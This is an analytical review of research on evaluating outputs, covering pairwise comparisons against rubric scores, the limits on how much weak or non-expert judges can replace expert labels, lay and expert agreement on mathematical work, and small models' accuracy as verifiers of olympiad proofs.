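Developers could instead ask each judge to score every output. Scores carry more information than comparisons because they can show whether an output is good enough and how much better it is than another. But scoring requires a consistent standard, and one judge may be stricter than another or become stricter over the afternoon. If c is a judge's leniency, a score is c plus perceived quality. When the judge compares two outputs side by side, c is the same for both and cancels. The surface term cancels only if both outputs are equally polished. Comparisons should therefore work better than scores when judges' standards vary or their scales are too coarse, but they do not correct a surface bias that judges share.

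Yang's talk was about an experiment that tested both methods on 51 practising lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, took 30 legal tasks, such as analysing a court order, from a collection compiled by the legal AI company Harvey. For each task, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write outputs at three quality levels by telling it to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including precision and completeness. A lawyer saw one output from each level for each task, and either scored all three with a rubric (an expert-written list of criteria worth points) or compared them in pairs.

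Comparisons favoured the output from the higher level 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The gap was much larger after pooling. Spearman's rank correlation between the pooled order and the intended one, which is 1 when the orders match and about 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes and a rubric score took 4.7.

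Majority voting explains most of the difference between 66.9% and 0.908. The lawyers made 1,530 comparisons, or 17 for each pair of levels on each task. A majority of 17 independent votes that are each 67% accurate is right about 93% of the time. Extra rubric scores don't necessarily help in the same way. As Yang and colleagues point out, if the criteria favour a different order on average, more scoring only makes that order more stable.

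It is less clear that the intended order was right. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience judged the differences between levels realistic, and an AI judge preferred "excellent" to "good" in 69 of 100 pairs. But the higher-level output was also longer in 99.3% of the human comparisons. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues generated new lower-level outputs that were longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers returned to make 300 comparisons. The excellent outputs won 43.7% of these, down from 70.3% for the original versions of the same pairs.

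The researchers assume that being longer helps an excellent output as much as being shorter hurts it. On that assumption, length accounts for 13.3 of the 20.3 points by which the original win rate exceeded chance, and everything else accounts for 7.0. With length balanced, the excellent outputs would win 57% of the time. That is only slightly better than the rubrics' 54.2%, although the two figures come from different sets of comparisons and nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. The estimate is also imprecise, since the share of the advantage unrelated to length could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

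The longer rewrites may also have contained more useful analysis, in which case the lawyers were right to prefer them. But if the excellent outputs were better, pooling their votes would have made the result worse, because a majority of 101 votes, each right 43.7% of the time, is right only about 10% of the time. The lawyers' expertise alone did not remove the influence of length, or at least of something that came with it.

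In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) argues that AI judges are also better at comparing than at scoring. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, and the stronger GPT-5 both scored 480 answers, and Sood used GPT-5's scores as a stand-in for the truth. The two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.39, and GPT-4.1-nano gave 61% of the answers exactly 0.85. But when GPT-4.1-nano gave two answers different scores, GPT-5 put them in the same order 73.6% of the time.

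This is weak evidence for asking judges to compare, because Sood derived the comparisons from the scores. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.39 implies that the two judges order about 63% of pairs the same way, close to the 64% Sood reports when ties count as half. For answers to the same prompt, agreement reached 84.6% on 26 untied pairs, but 18 of those pairs were easy to judge because they included an answer from a deliberately unhelpful system. GPT-4.1-nano got all 18 right and only 4 of the other 8.

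A cleaner test appears in Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, a draft paper that asked the same AI judges for scores, comparisons and rankings. The outputs were 2,046 written descriptions of what happened in simulated spacecraft landings, and the simulator's own reward decided which outcome was better. Two Gemini models, a weaker one (Flash-Lite) and a stronger one (Flash), either scored each description from 0 to 10, compared two directly, or ranked a whole group. Counting ties as half, Yu found these accuracies:

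| Judge | Scoring | Ranking a group | Comparing two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% |
| Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% |

Flash, the stronger judge, was slightly better than Flash-Lite at ranking and slightly worse at scoring. It gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half of the pairs ended in a tie. Ties explain much of the gap between ranking and scoring. Without them, scoring was roughly 63% accurate for Flash-Lite and 61% for Flash, although the remaining pairs are presumably easier. A finer scale might therefore recover some of the lost accuracy. When two landings were nearly equal, all three methods were close to chance.

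The low accuracies are also partly due to how the simulator calculates reward. Many landers that ran out of time were already standing still on both legs, but they received no landing bonus because their engines were still firing slightly. The instructions did not mention the engines, so it is harsh to count the judges' choices about these landers as errors.

Taken together, the experiments suggest that comparisons rank outputs better than scores do, with the largest advantage where scores bunch together. Comparisons don't help when a developer needs to know whether an output is good enough.

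### When scores can recover the true order

Developers often want to rank models rather than single outputs, and they may have many scores from an AI judge but no expert labels. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) analyses when such scores determine the true order of the models. Whether they do depends on how many levels the scoring scale has.

Suppose a judge marks each proof as correct or incorrect. Let b be the share of a model's proofs that are correct, a the share of correct proofs the judge accepts, and f the false acceptance rate, the share of incorrect proofs the judge accepts. The judge then accepts a share

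f + b(a − f)

of the model's proofs. If a is larger than f, and both are the same for every model, then a model with more correct proofs gets more acceptances. The judge can be poor. With a = 60% and f = 50%, a model that is right 70% of the time gets 57% of its proofs accepted, and one that is right 40% of the time gets 54%. Given enough proofs, the order is clear without any expert labels, although the scores themselves are badly off.

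With three or more levels, this no longer works unless we know more about the judge. Suppose a proof can score 0 for incorrect, 1 for nearly complete and 2 for correct, and the judge scores 100 proofs each from models A and B. A gets 40 zeros and 60 ones, while B gets 65 zeros and 35 twos. If the judge is accurate, B is ahead, with an average of 0.70 to A's 0.60.

But suppose the judge marks a quarter of all nearly complete proofs as incorrect and makes no other mistakes. Then A wrote 80 nearly complete proofs, 20 of which the judge marked incorrect, and 20 proofs that really were incorrect. A's true average is 0.80, so A is ahead. Both explanations fit the scores perfectly, and more scores from the same judge would never show which is right. Experts could find out by checking a sample of the proofs that got 0.

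The two-level result depends on the judge having the same error rates for every model, and surface features can make those rates differ. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct proofs from either of two models, but accepts 10% of incorrect proofs from the model that writes plainly and 40% from the one that writes fluently. If the plain writer is right 60% of the time, the judge accepts 58% of its proofs. If the fluent writer is right 50% of the time, the judge accepts 65%. The worse model then ranks higher, even with the simpler scale.

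### How many expert labels a judge can save

Since some mistakes don't cancel, developers need expert labels to detect them. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a limit on how much a cheap judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed when the judge is no better at judging than the model is at the task.

A fairly accurate judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model X gets those 80 and 5 others right, while Model Y gets the same 80 and 15 others right. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, X scores 95 because it shares 15 of the judge's 20 mistakes. Y is the more accurate model but scores 85, because it shares only 5 of them.

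The usual remedy combines both kinds of label. The judge marks a large set of the model's outputs, and experts mark a small random sample that the judge also marks. Then

estimated score = judge's average on the large set + average of (expert's mark − judge's mark) on the sample

On average this gives the correct score, whatever the judge's bias. Its precision depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's marks and the experts'. Dorner and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited marks from the judge and the best weighting of the two kinds of label, adding the judge's marks can reduce the number of expert labels needed for a given precision by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²). This limit applies to any unbiased method that samples outputs uniformly and uses right-or-wrong marks.

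They then show that ρ² cannot exceed ½ if the judge agrees with experts at least half the time but no more often than the model gets the task right. The factor is therefore at most 2, so 100 expert labels plus any number of marks from the judge are worth no more than 200 expert labels alone.

The actual saving can be much smaller. If 80% of a model's proofs are correct, a judge that accepts every proof agrees with experts 80% of the time, but its marks contain no information and save no expert labels. If instead the judge wrongly rejects 10% of all proofs and wrongly accepts another 10%, ρ is 0.375, and 100 expert labels combined with the judge's marks are as informative as about 116 expert labels alone.

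A judge that usually agrees with experts can also misrank two models whose scores are close. At 90% agreement, it could overrate one model by 10 percentage points and underrate the other by 10. Without expert labels, a ranking of the two would be safe only if their scores differed by more than 20 points.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found savings above a factor of 2 only when the strongest models judged a much weaker one. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers, the factor stayed below 2 for all six models when GPT-4 was the judge.

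The proof doesn't cover every use of comparisons, because a model's score in comparisons is the share it wins. A model that wins half scores 50%, and most useful judges agree with experts more than half the time. The correlation formula still applies. For a model that wins half its comparisons, a judge with 85% agreement and balanced errors has a ρ of 0.7, which gives a factor of 1.96.

The limit applies to people as well as AI judges. If the majority vote of crowdworkers is less accurate than the model they are assessing, their labels can save at most half of the expert labels, however many of them vote. Exceeding this limit requires a judge that is clearly better at judging than the model is at the task. For the standard correction, Dorner and colleagues show that a judge making half as many mistakes as the model raises the limit from a twofold to a fourfold reduction in expert labels.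 Whether non-expert judges of proofs have that advantage depends on the generator-verifier gap, and measuring that gap also takes expert labels.

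## How well human non-experts rank expert work

Two experiments in mathematics education come close to the situation in AI training where non-experts would judge expert-level work. In both, people with little mathematical training compared pairs of mathematical texts, and researchers checked the resulting ranking against mathematicians' ranking.

### Calculus answers judged by people who had never studied calculus

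In the earlier experiment, from 2014, Jones and Alcock, in *Peer assessment without assessment criteria*, gave first-year mathematics students 15 minutes to describe this function of two variables:

- f(x, y) = 0 when x < 0
- f(x, y) = x² when x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0
- f(x, y) = −x when x ≥ 0 and y < 0

The students had to discuss the function's limits, continuity and partial derivatives, using any mixture of words, symbols and diagrams. A function is continuous at a point if its value does not jump there. This one jumps at x = 1 and y = 0, where it equals 1 but changes to −1 if y moves slightly below 0. Many students missed this. One student complained that at least half of the answers they read had called the function continuous everywhere.

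Three groups of judges then compared the answers in pairs, without marking criteria, and chose the one in each pair that showed better conceptual understanding. The experts were lecturers and postgraduates in mathematics, and the peers were 193 of the students themselves. The novices were nine social-science postgraduates who had stopped studying mathematics at secondary school and had never taken a calculus course.

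Jones and Alcock turned each group's choices into a ranking of 168 answers. They also split the experts into two random halves, and did the same with the peers, to see how closely the rankings from the two halves agreed. To keep the comparison fair, they used 1,217 judgements from each half and 1,217 from the novices, so each answer appeared in an average of 14 or 15 comparisons per ranking.

| Rankings compared | Correlation | Implied agreement on a random pair |
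|---|---|---|
| Experts with experts | .86 | 83% |
| Peers with experts | .77 | 78% |
| Peers with peers | .72 | 76% |
| Novices with experts | .64 | 72% |

Jones and Alcock report the correlations but not the percentages. Those come from a standard formula, which assumes that both sets of scores are normally distributed. If the scores have correlation r, then

P(same order) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

In each ranking, the first answer of a random pair has some lead over the second, which may be negative. The two leads have the same correlation r as the scores, and the rankings agree when the leads have the same sign. The formula gives the probability that they agree.

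So the novices' ranking would match the experts' on about 72% of pairs, averaged over easy and hard pairs. On the same assumptions, the rankings would match on 88% of pairs when the answers are two standard deviations apart on the experts' scale, but only 56% when they are a quarter of a standard deviation apart. Two outputs sampled from the same AI model will often be close in quality, so a developer might see agreement closer to 56%. These percentages are for pooled rankings, and a single novice's vote would presumably match the experts less often.

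Even so, the novices did better than Jones and Alcock had expected. In interviews afterwards, the novices justified their choices by presentation alone. One preferred an answer for its order and diagrams but admitted, "I don't really understand the maths of it". An expert, by contrast, marked down another answer for the claim that the function was continuous everywhere.

Presentation was useful evidence here because students who understood more also tended to write more. Jones and Alcock used the file size of each scanned page as a rough measure of length. File size had a rank correlation of .45 with both the experts' ranking and the novices' ranking. A judge who always chose the larger file would agree with the experts on about 65% of pairs.

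Length explains only part of the agreement between the two rankings, though. If file size were all they had in common, their correlation would be about .45 × .45, or .20, but it was .64. The novices must have responded to other features that go with understanding, such as clear diagrams or a sensible order, and perhaps to some of the content. These features helped them rank answers by students who were sitting a test and not trying to impress a novice.

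The novices also agreed closely among themselves. Their ranking had an internal consistency of .97, where 1 is perfect, compared with .73 to .93 for the four expert and peer halves. The .97 may be too high, because the software chose each pair based on earlier results, which can inflate this measure. Jones and Alcock also did not test a second panel of novices. Although the novices' ranking was the most consistent, it agreed least with the experts'. Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, a review of their research group's work, describe the novices in this experiment as unreliable, which is hard to reconcile with the .97.

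The peers had a different weakness in that many of them shared the mistakes they were judging. The student who complained about continuity worried that classmates who held the false belief would mark correct answers down. More votes would not fix that, for the reasons given in the previous section. When the software happened to show students their own answer, they chose it all 29 times, and Jones and Alcock removed those comparisons. The peers still came closer to the experts than the novices did. Jones and Inglis report that students also fell between non-experts and experts in several later studies.

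### Forty-word descriptions of proof

Davies, Alcock and Jones (2019), in *What do mathematicians mean by proof?*, removed many of the cues novices could use. They asked 130 undergraduates and 45 research mathematicians to explain in at most 40 words what mathematicians mean by proof. They typeset all 175 answers in the same format so that handwriting and layout could not influence anyone.

Twenty-nine research mathematicians and ten people who had not studied mathematics beyond the age of 16 compared the answers in pairs. Two of the non-experts were professionals with expertise in English. The median time per comparison was 10.6 seconds for the mathematicians and 14.9 seconds for the non-experts.

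Davies and colleagues measured reliability by repeatedly splitting each group into random halves and correlating the rankings from the two halves. The median correlation was .68 for the mathematicians and .39 for the non-experts. The two groups' full rankings had a correlation of .54. By the same formula as before, these correlations correspond to agreement on 74%, 63% and 68% of random pairs, respectively.

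The mathematicians seemed to be judging content. They tended to favour answers that described proof as an argument or a chain of reasoning. Such descriptions appeared in 80% of the mathematicians' own answers but only 21% of the students'. Students referred to truth or certainty more often than mathematicians did, but this made no difference to an answer's rank. One student's answer came 11th out of 175 despite clumsy phrasing and "your" in place of "you're".

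Davies and colleagues take the lower figures for non-experts as evidence that the mathematicians used knowledge the non-experts lacked. That is probably right, but some of the gap between the two rankings is noise, because a ranking built from inconsistent votes will correlate poorly with any other ranking, even if the votes are right on average.

A standard correction estimates how strongly the two groups' rankings would correlate with unlimited judges of the same kind. If two half-panels correlate at r, the full panel has a reliability of 2r/(1 + r), which gives .81 for the mathematicians and .56 for the non-experts. Dividing .54 by the square root of .81 × .56 gives a correlation of about .80, which means the two groups would agree on about 80% of pairs. This is a rough estimate from ten people, and it assumes that errors in the two rankings are unrelated.

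The people judging descriptions of proof disagreed with each other a lot, so adding more of them would help. If the calculus novices were as consistent as the .97 suggests, adding more would have changed little, and most of their disagreement with the experts would have remained. The calculus novices may have agreed more with each other because the answers they judged had many surface features they could all go by, while the short typeset descriptions of proof had few. But the tasks differed in too many other ways to be sure.

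Neither experiment compared complete proofs. One false step makes a proof incorrect, whereas a calculus answer with one false claim can still show more understanding than the answer it is compared with. A description of proof has no theorem to establish. It is unclear whether anyone has asked people without mathematical training to compare complete proofs written by AI systems. Researchers have more closely studied how people judge proofs one at a time.

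### Judging one proof at a time

Most of this research uses students, who know more mathematics than the general public but often could not write the proofs they judge. Selden and Selden gave eight undergraduates four arguments for a theorem about divisibility by 3. At first the students judged which arguments were correct no better than chance, but they improved as the interviewer's questions made them reconsider.

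In a 2005 study, Lara Alcock and Keith Weber gave 13 mathematics undergraduates a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Weber reports that six rejected it, but only two of the six had a legitimate mathematical reason. Someone who saw only their votes could not tell that the other four had rejected it for a bad reason.

Inglis and Alcock compared 12 research mathematicians with 18 first-year undergraduates, who had completed two semesters of proof-based calculus and algebra. Everyone read six short arguments on a screen, with no time limit, and accepted or rejected each one. Four of the arguments were the ones Selden and Selden had used.

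| Argument | Mathematicians accepting (of 12) | Undergraduates accepting (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| *Clearly flawed* | | |
| Odd and even cases, with faulty algebra | 0 | 9 |
| Proof of the converse | 0 | 11 |
| Infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1, with a false step | 0 | 8 |
| *Disputed* | | |
| Clumsy proof by contradiction | 7 | 11 |
| "n·n = 3x, thus 3 divides n" | 5 | 4 |
| Integral of 1/x, using a limit | 6 | 11 |

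As a group, the undergraduates were no more suspicious of arguments that every mathematician rejected than of arguments that about half the mathematicians accepted. They accepted the clearly flawed arguments 28 times out of 54 (52%) and the disputed ones 48% of the time.

The proof of the converse has the same fault as the polished argument in the first section, and the proof by contradiction is close to the clumsy one. Eleven undergraduates accepted each. These verdicts allow a rough prediction of what would happen if the same readers had to choose between the two. Suppose a reader who accepts only one of the arguments picks that one, and a reader who accepts both or neither picks at random. If h is the share of readers who accept the correct proof and f is the share who accept the flawed one, the correct proof wins a share

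1/2 + (h − f)/2

of the votes. For the undergraduates, h and f are equal, so the choice comes out at 50–50. For the mathematicians, h is 7/12 and f is 0, which gives 79%. The true figure for mathematicians would probably be higher, because those who rejected both arguments would still have seen that the clumsy one came much nearer to a proof.

A side-by-side comparison might help undergraduates too, because one argument starts with the assumption that n is not a multiple of 3 and the other has n = 3m near the start. Inglis and Alcock presented the arguments one after another, so we can't tell from their results whether readers would notice the difference.

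### Where readers look

Inglis and Alcock also recorded readers' eye movements. The two groups did not differ significantly in total reading time, but undergraduates spent 55% of their time looking at formulae and mathematicians 45%. Both groups looked at formulae for a similar time, about 370 seconds for undergraduates and 349 for mathematicians. The mathematicians spent longer on the words around the formulae, where a proof mostly states how its steps connect.

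Mathematicians also moved their eyes from one line to another about 50% more often, mainly between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock examined this more closely in the argument about primes of the form 4k + 1 (those that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, such as 5 and 13). The argument starts from the assumption that there are only finitely many such primes. Their product plus 4 also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and none of them divides it.

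To get a contradiction, the argument relies on the false claim that every number leaving a remainder of 1 has a prime factor that also leaves a remainder of 1. For example, 9 leaves a remainder of 1, but its only prime factor, 3, does not. Because the theorem is true, readers can't detect the error from the conclusion. All 12 mathematicians rejected the argument, but 8 of the 18 undergraduates accepted it.

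Some lines in this argument need a warrant, an unstated reason why they follow, while others only introduce a definition. Inglis and Alcock counted how often readers looked from a line to the one before it and back. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times on transitions that needed a warrant than on those that did not. For undergraduates, the difference was 5.0. The students were therefore looking for missing reasons in roughly the right places, but less persistently than the mathematicians.

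That is encouraging for training non-expert judges, since persistence may be easier to teach than mathematics. But eye movements do not show whether a reader understood the text. A student might reread the false line about prime factors without thinking to test it on 9.

The recordings also cast doubt on what experts say about their own methods. In Weber's interviews, mathematicians described skimming a whole proof for its structure before checking the details. In the eye-tracking experiment, mathematicians first looked at a proof's last line about halfway through their reading time. One said afterwards that she usually scans a proof first, but her eye movements did not match this. Short proofs may not need a preliminary scan, and the result may not apply to research papers. Still, a developer who bases instructions for non-expert judges on what experts say they do could teach a method that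 the experts do not use.

### Where mathematicians disagree

Any measure of agreement with experts depends on how far the experts agree with each other. Weber gave eight mathematicians three flawed arguments, which Inglis and Alcock later gave to 12 more. All 20 mathematicians rejected all three arguments. The arguments were short and their flaws were plain, so these results are weak evidence of how far experts agree on long research proofs.

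Experts agreed much less about arguments with no obvious fault. Seven of Weber's eight mathematicians accepted the clumsy proof by contradiction, but only 7 of the 12 in the later study did. One of those who rejected it thought it had most of the right ingredients in the wrong order. Five of Weber's mathematicians rejected the argument that jumps from n·n = 3x to "3 divides n", two accepted it, and one could not decide without knowing which theorems the student was allowed to use.

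These disagreements are mostly about how much a proof has to explain. Davies and colleagues cite a survey of nearly 100 mathematicians by Weber and Jennifer Czocher that shows a similar pattern. More than 98% accepted two ordinary textbook proofs and rejected an argument from examples. They disagreed about a computer-assisted proof, which 62% accepted, and a purely visual one, which 39% accepted.

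Differences in strictness may matter less in comparing two proofs than in judging one. A strict mathematician and a lenient one can disagree about whether an argument with a gap counts as a proof and still both prefer it to a proof of the converse. They are more likely to disagree when one proof leaves out a step and the other includes it but explains it badly.

Experts may also lack expertise in other branches of their own subject. None of Weber's eight mathematicians specialised in number theory. When they read a correct published proof in that field, about odd perfect numbers, four accepted it, one called it probably correct, and three could not decide about one of its steps. One mathematician said that he would probably just believe published proofs in unfamiliar fields. A developer who hires mathematicians to judge proofs from every branch of mathematics will therefore get some non-expert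 judgements.

Surface features and reputation also influence experts. Four of Weber's participants said they were more inclined to assume that an odd-looking step was wrong if a student had written it. Jones and Inglis report that expert judges of secondary-school mathematics said untidy presentation counted against an answer, as did errors. In work by primary-school children, writing skill predicted the ranking as well as numeracy did. If experts and non-experts both prefer tidy work, high agreement between them overstates how much mathematics the non-experts have recognised.

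### Training readers and giving them tools

The eye-tracking results suggested teaching students to look for missing reasons. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis did this in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, using slides that took about 20 minutes to study. Students read instructions to identify the main idea in each line of a proof and explain it using earlier lines or things they already knew. They then saw an example and practised on a proof, without feedback.

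Hodds and colleagues randomly assigned 76 mathematics undergraduates to study either these slides or a passage on the history of right-angled triangles. Both groups then read a proof that there are infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 3, commented on it line by line, and took a comprehension test on it. Trained students gave an average of 6.0 explanations that used a definition or result not written in the proof, while the others gave 3.2. The trained group also scored 0.95 standard deviations higher on the test. If scores are normally distributed, the average trained student did better than about 83% of the untrained ones.

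This is a large effect for such a short lesson. In another experiment, a 15-minute version that students studied by themselves during a lecture also improved comprehension, and the benefit was still present 20 days later.

Explaining the proof for students has worked less well. Hodds and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with e-Proofs, computer presentations that add highlighting, arrows and recorded commentary to a written proof. Students who studied an e-Proof retained less than students who spent the same time with the plain text, possibly because the e-Proof gave them less reason to work things out themselves.

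It is uncertain how much self-explanation would help a non-expert judge. Hodds and colleagues tested whether students understood a correct proof, not whether they could spot an incorrect one. Someone reading to understand assumes that each step holds and looks for the reason. If a step is false, they might notice that no reason works, or they might invent one. The students also knew enough mathematics to supply the missing reasons. A person who hasn't learned about prime factorisation can't explain a line by recalling a theorem about it, however carefully they read.

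Software can take over some of this work. *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that lets readers try out a written proof on particular numbers. One example is the theorem that x² − 1 is not prime for any whole number x greater than 2. The reader moves a slider to choose x, and each step of the proof shows the resulting values. The theorem excludes x = 2, where x² − 1 is 3, a prime. If the reader chooses 2, the interface marks the steps that fail. Clicking on a statement shows which earlier steps it depends on and which later steps use it.

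An AI model translates the written proof into Lean, and the software runs the Lean version on the chosen number to produce these values. In a study with 16 participants, those who used the interface answered questions about proofs more correctly and in more detail than those who had the proof and a chatbot. An instructor also preferred the interface users' descriptions of the proofs.

A tool like this could plausibly help judges, because a reader needs to try numbers to find the false step about prime factors. However, Kambhamettu and colleagues tested comprehension, and their prototype handles only the fairly simple algebraic proofs common in introductory courses. Using it to judge correctness would also raise the translation problem described earlier, since the AI model might repair a faulty step while writing the Lean version.

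### Translation, factual answers and fiction

Researchers in other fields have also compared expert and lay judges, and some found differences large enough to change which work ranked first.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators reassess leading systems from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. The translators saw whole documents, translated from English to German and from Chinese to English, and marked individual errors. Their ranking of the systems differed substantially from the crowdworkers' original ranking, and they rated human translations clearly above machine output. Some automatic quality measures agreed with the translators more closely than the crowdworkers did.

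The translators had more expertise but also used a more detailed method, so expertise may not account for the whole difference. The translation systems are now long out of date, but the finding about judges led the competition's organisers to use professional translators' error annotations to test automatic quality measures.

Like a translation, an answer to a factual question can read fluently and still be wrong. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that many kinds of error affected people's overall ratings of AI-written text, but that people gave too little weight to factual mistakes. The researchers also had AI models write in more and less assertive styles, and found that annotators underestimated the factual errors in assertive text.

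Developers sometimes try to improve comparisons by asking judges to list errors before choosing between two outputs. If a confident tone also makes judges miss errors, the list will be biased in the same direction as the choice.

Omissions are another problem for non-experts. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields to compare pairs of paragraph-length answers and explain their choices, and completeness was one of the things the experts looked for. A reader can sometimes check a claim that is present, but noticing that an important one is missing usually takes knowledge of the subject. A proof can also omit a case, although its reader can at least compare the cases covered with the wording of the theorem.

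Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) found that expert and general readers could prefer different fiction. For their study, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, AI models and writers with graduate training in creative writing wrote short passages in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing which were AI-generated.

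When the models were given only prompts, expert readers strongly preferred the human writers' passages for quality and for faithfulness to the author's style. General readers did not share this preference. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT by training it further on each author's complete works. After that, expert readers preferred the AI passages on both counts, and general readers' preferences also shifted toward the AI passages.

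So whether lay and expert readers agreed depended on which model had written the text. A developer who had tested lay judges only on the fine-tuned model's passages would have found that they broadly agreed with the experts, and would not have seen how much the two groups disagreed about the prompted models' passages. Fiction has no equivalent of a false step in a proof, so the disagreement does not necessarily mean that the lay readers were wrong.

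## How well weaker AI models judge stronger models' proofs

AI judges are easier to test on complete proofs than human judges, because a model can read thousands of proofs cheaply. Researchers have experts grade proofs written by AI models, then measure how often another model reaches the same verdict.

### Small and large judges on olympiad proofs

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six models as judges of proofs for problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. Two were large commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other four were smaller and free for anyone to download, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. Each judge saw only the problem and a proof, with no reference solution or marking scheme,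 and had to label the proof correct or incorrect. Experts had graded two of the three sets of proofs on a 0–7 scale, and only a 7 counted as correct.

Naik and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct proofs a judge accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects. A judge that accepts everything scores 50%. Averaged over the three sets and three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

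Small judges did worse than large judges almost entirely because they accepted more flawed proofs. On average, their rate of accepting flawed proofs was 13.3 percentage points higher, while the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by 1.1 points. Naik and colleagues call accepting a flawed proof a false negative, but some other papers call it a false positive.

The small judges were also less consistent. Naik and colleagues asked for each verdict three times and counted how often all three agreed, and the small judges did up to 25% worse. The prompt also mattered a great deal, even for large models. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by about 27 points because it made the model reject many correct proofs.

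These results compare weak judges with strong judges, which is different from testing whether a weak judge can supervise a strong author. One of the three sets contains proofs by OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all from the first half of 2025. The small judges are newer and may be about as good at mathematics as those models. The experiment therefore shows what a developer loses by using a cheaper judge, but it is weaker evidence about supervising a model much stronger than the judge.

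### Repeating a mistake or repairing it

Naik and colleagues read the judges' explanations and found two common ways of accepting a flawed proof. Sometimes the judge repeats the proof's reasoning, including the mistake, and approves it. In one example, a proof combined inequalities invalidly, and GPT-OSS-120B repeated the steps without objecting. At other times, the judge repairs the proof without saying so. When another proof left out part of a case analysis, the same model made up the missing justification and accepted the proof.

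The student argument that jumps from n·n = 3x to "3 divides n" is easy to repair in this way. A model that has learned the theorem about primes can supply the missing reason without noticing that the student left it out. A beginner who doesn't know the theorem cannot make this mistake. Knowledge helps a judge decide whether a step is true, but the judge also has to check whether the author justified it.

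Better prompts reduced both failures. Naik and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, search for prompts that would lead GPT-OSS-120B to the errors in 140 flawed proofs. It found 12 prompts, and at least one of them led the model to the right error in 137 of the proofs. One prompt tells the judge to try fixing the proof and to reject it if it needs real changes, which makes use of the repair habit. No single prompt was enough, and the strictest caught 108 of the 140 errors. The researchers relied on notes by another model, GPT-5 Mini, to decide what counted as the right error, and checked 15 of those notes by hand.

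The final version of the judge makes 12 calls to the model and accepts a proof if at least 8 approve. Five calls use a general grading prompt, and seven use specialised prompts, such as one to check that every theorem's conditions hold or that the proof establishes exactly what the problem asked. Requiring all 12 calls to approve would reject too many correct proofs to be useful, since some of the prompts reject over a third of them on their own.

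According to Naik and colleagues, this raised the small models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points and their self-consistency by up to 15.9 points. They also report Qwen3.5-35B going from 75.5% to 85.2% on one set, a gain of 9.7 points, slightly more than their stated maximum. Running the best single prompt 12 times did not work as well, because answers to the same prompt tend to share mistakes. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt made little difference.

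With the 12 calls, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 14% of the flawed proofs in IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 proofs, and rejected 14% of the correct ones. GPT-5.2 accepted 5% of the flawed proofs. The share of accepted proofs that are correct also depends on how many were correct to begin with. At GPT-OSS-120B's error rates, 86% of accepted proofs would be correct if half of all the proofs were, but only 41% if one in ten were.

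The 12-call judge also depended on experts. Naik and colleagues used 200 expert-graded proofs to develop it and another 400 to choose the final version. The gains carried over to other models and other sets of olympiad proofs, which suggests that the prompts are fairly general. But in a field with no expert grades, users couldn't confirm that the prompts still work.

### Picking a winner or scoring every proof

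A developer who wants the best of several proofs can have a judge compare them in a tournament. In a knockout, the loser of each comparison drops out, so n proofs need n − 1 comparisons. An all-pairs tournament compares every proof with every other and picks the one with the most wins, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. For 16 proofs, a knockout takes 15 comparisons and an all-pairs tournament takes 120. For 256 proofs, the numbers are 255 and 32,640.

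The extra comparisons in an all-pairs tournament make the best proof less likely to lose by chance. Suppose a judge prefers the best of 16 proofs to any rival 80% of the time, with independent errors. In a knockout, this proof must win four rounds in a row, which has a 0.8⁴, or 41%, chance of happening. In an all-pairs tournament, it wins 12 of its 15 comparisons on average, which is usually enough to come first. Neither format helps against a flawed proof that reliably fools the judge, and a larger set of proofs is more likely to contain one.

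The alternative is to score each proof separately and pick the one with the highest score. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) compared this with both kinds of tournament. They had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 contest problems from 2025, and experts scored all 464 proofs from 0 to 7. The judge was also o3, so it was no weaker than the model that wrote the proofs.

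The scoring method ProofGrader takes the median of five scores from o3, which is given a reference solution and a marking scheme for the problem. The proofs it picked averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for those picked by an o3 judge limited to "correct" or "incorrect". Always picking the experts' favourite would have averaged 4.62. Both tournaments picked better proofs than chance would, but ProofGrader beat them at every number of candidates. Some of the comparison methods got worse as the number of candidates grew.

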